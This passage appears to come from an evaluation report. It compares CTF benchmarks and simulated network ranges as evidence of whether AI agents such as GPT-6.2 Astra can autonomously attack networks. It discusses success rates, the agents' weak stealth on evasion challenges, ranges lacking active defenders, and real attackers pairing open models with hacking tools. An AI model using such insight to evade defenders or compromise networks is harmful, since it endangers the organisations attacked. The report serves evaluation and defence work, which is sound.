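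AISI says the results support OpenAI's judgement that both Astra models have reached its Critical threshold, in part because the models carried out a new attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. That conclusion depends on how hardened the target was. Irregular found no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra on fully hardened targets, and Zero Energy had no one watching it and gave the agents unintended access. AISI's next version will separately test attacks that start outside the network and attacks that start from a foothold inside it, which should resolve part of this question.

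### What the ranges leave out

Zero Energy had automated controls, but no security team monitored it or responded to the attack. On The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, the agent faced no penalty for setting off alerts. These omissions could matter a great deal over a long attack. A defender would have had more than 15 hours to notice GPT-6.2 Astra's median run, and an agent that runs experiments will probably leave traces of the failed ones. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on only about half of Irregular's evasion challenges, which suggests that stealth is a weak point. A specialised CTF can therefore reveal a weakness that a range without defenders would not.

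The ranges also leave out a company's cloud services and its employees, whom a real attacker could try to deceive. Zero Energy is smaller than most corporate networks. Thesis9 notes that a small network offers fewer ways in but is easier to navigate, so its size could make the test harder or easier than a real attack.

Another limitation is that all twelve runs attacked the same network. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run, so it can beat Zero Energy reliably, with a true success rate of at least about 73% at 95% confidence. But the results are very little evidence of how many other companies' networks it could beat. AISI's expert CTF tier has only about 21 tasks, but they still provide far more variety than a single range. CTFs and ranges thus have opposite strengths, and an evaluator who uses only one of them loses important information.

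Before the Zero Energy results, Sperisen and colleagues argued that offensive cyber evaluations must move beyond CTFs and passive vulnerable systems to include active defenders. AISI has similar plans. Until there are results from tests with active defenders, even a perfect range score can't show whether an agent on a defended network would go unnoticed, keep its access or do serious damage.

### CTF scores and real attacks

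CTF scores are most useful as evidence about the parts of an attack. A model that solves expert challenges has skills an attacker could use, but the results for GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol show that those skills don't guarantee a complete attack. Range results are more direct evidence of whether a model can attack whole networks autonomously, and a CTF score near 100% can't replace them.

Many real attackers don't need a model that can do everything alone, and they can choose targets less secure than Zero Energy. In November 2026, the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI agents. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that attackers were combining ready-made hacking software with cheap open models or illicitly resold access. None of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and organisations that had neglected basic security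 were most at risk.

Open models have done worse on AISI's ranges than on its CTFs, but attackers are already using these models. A poor range result is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe to release. A person can plan the attack and give the model one step at a time, and in that case the model's CTF score may be the better guide to how much it would help that person.
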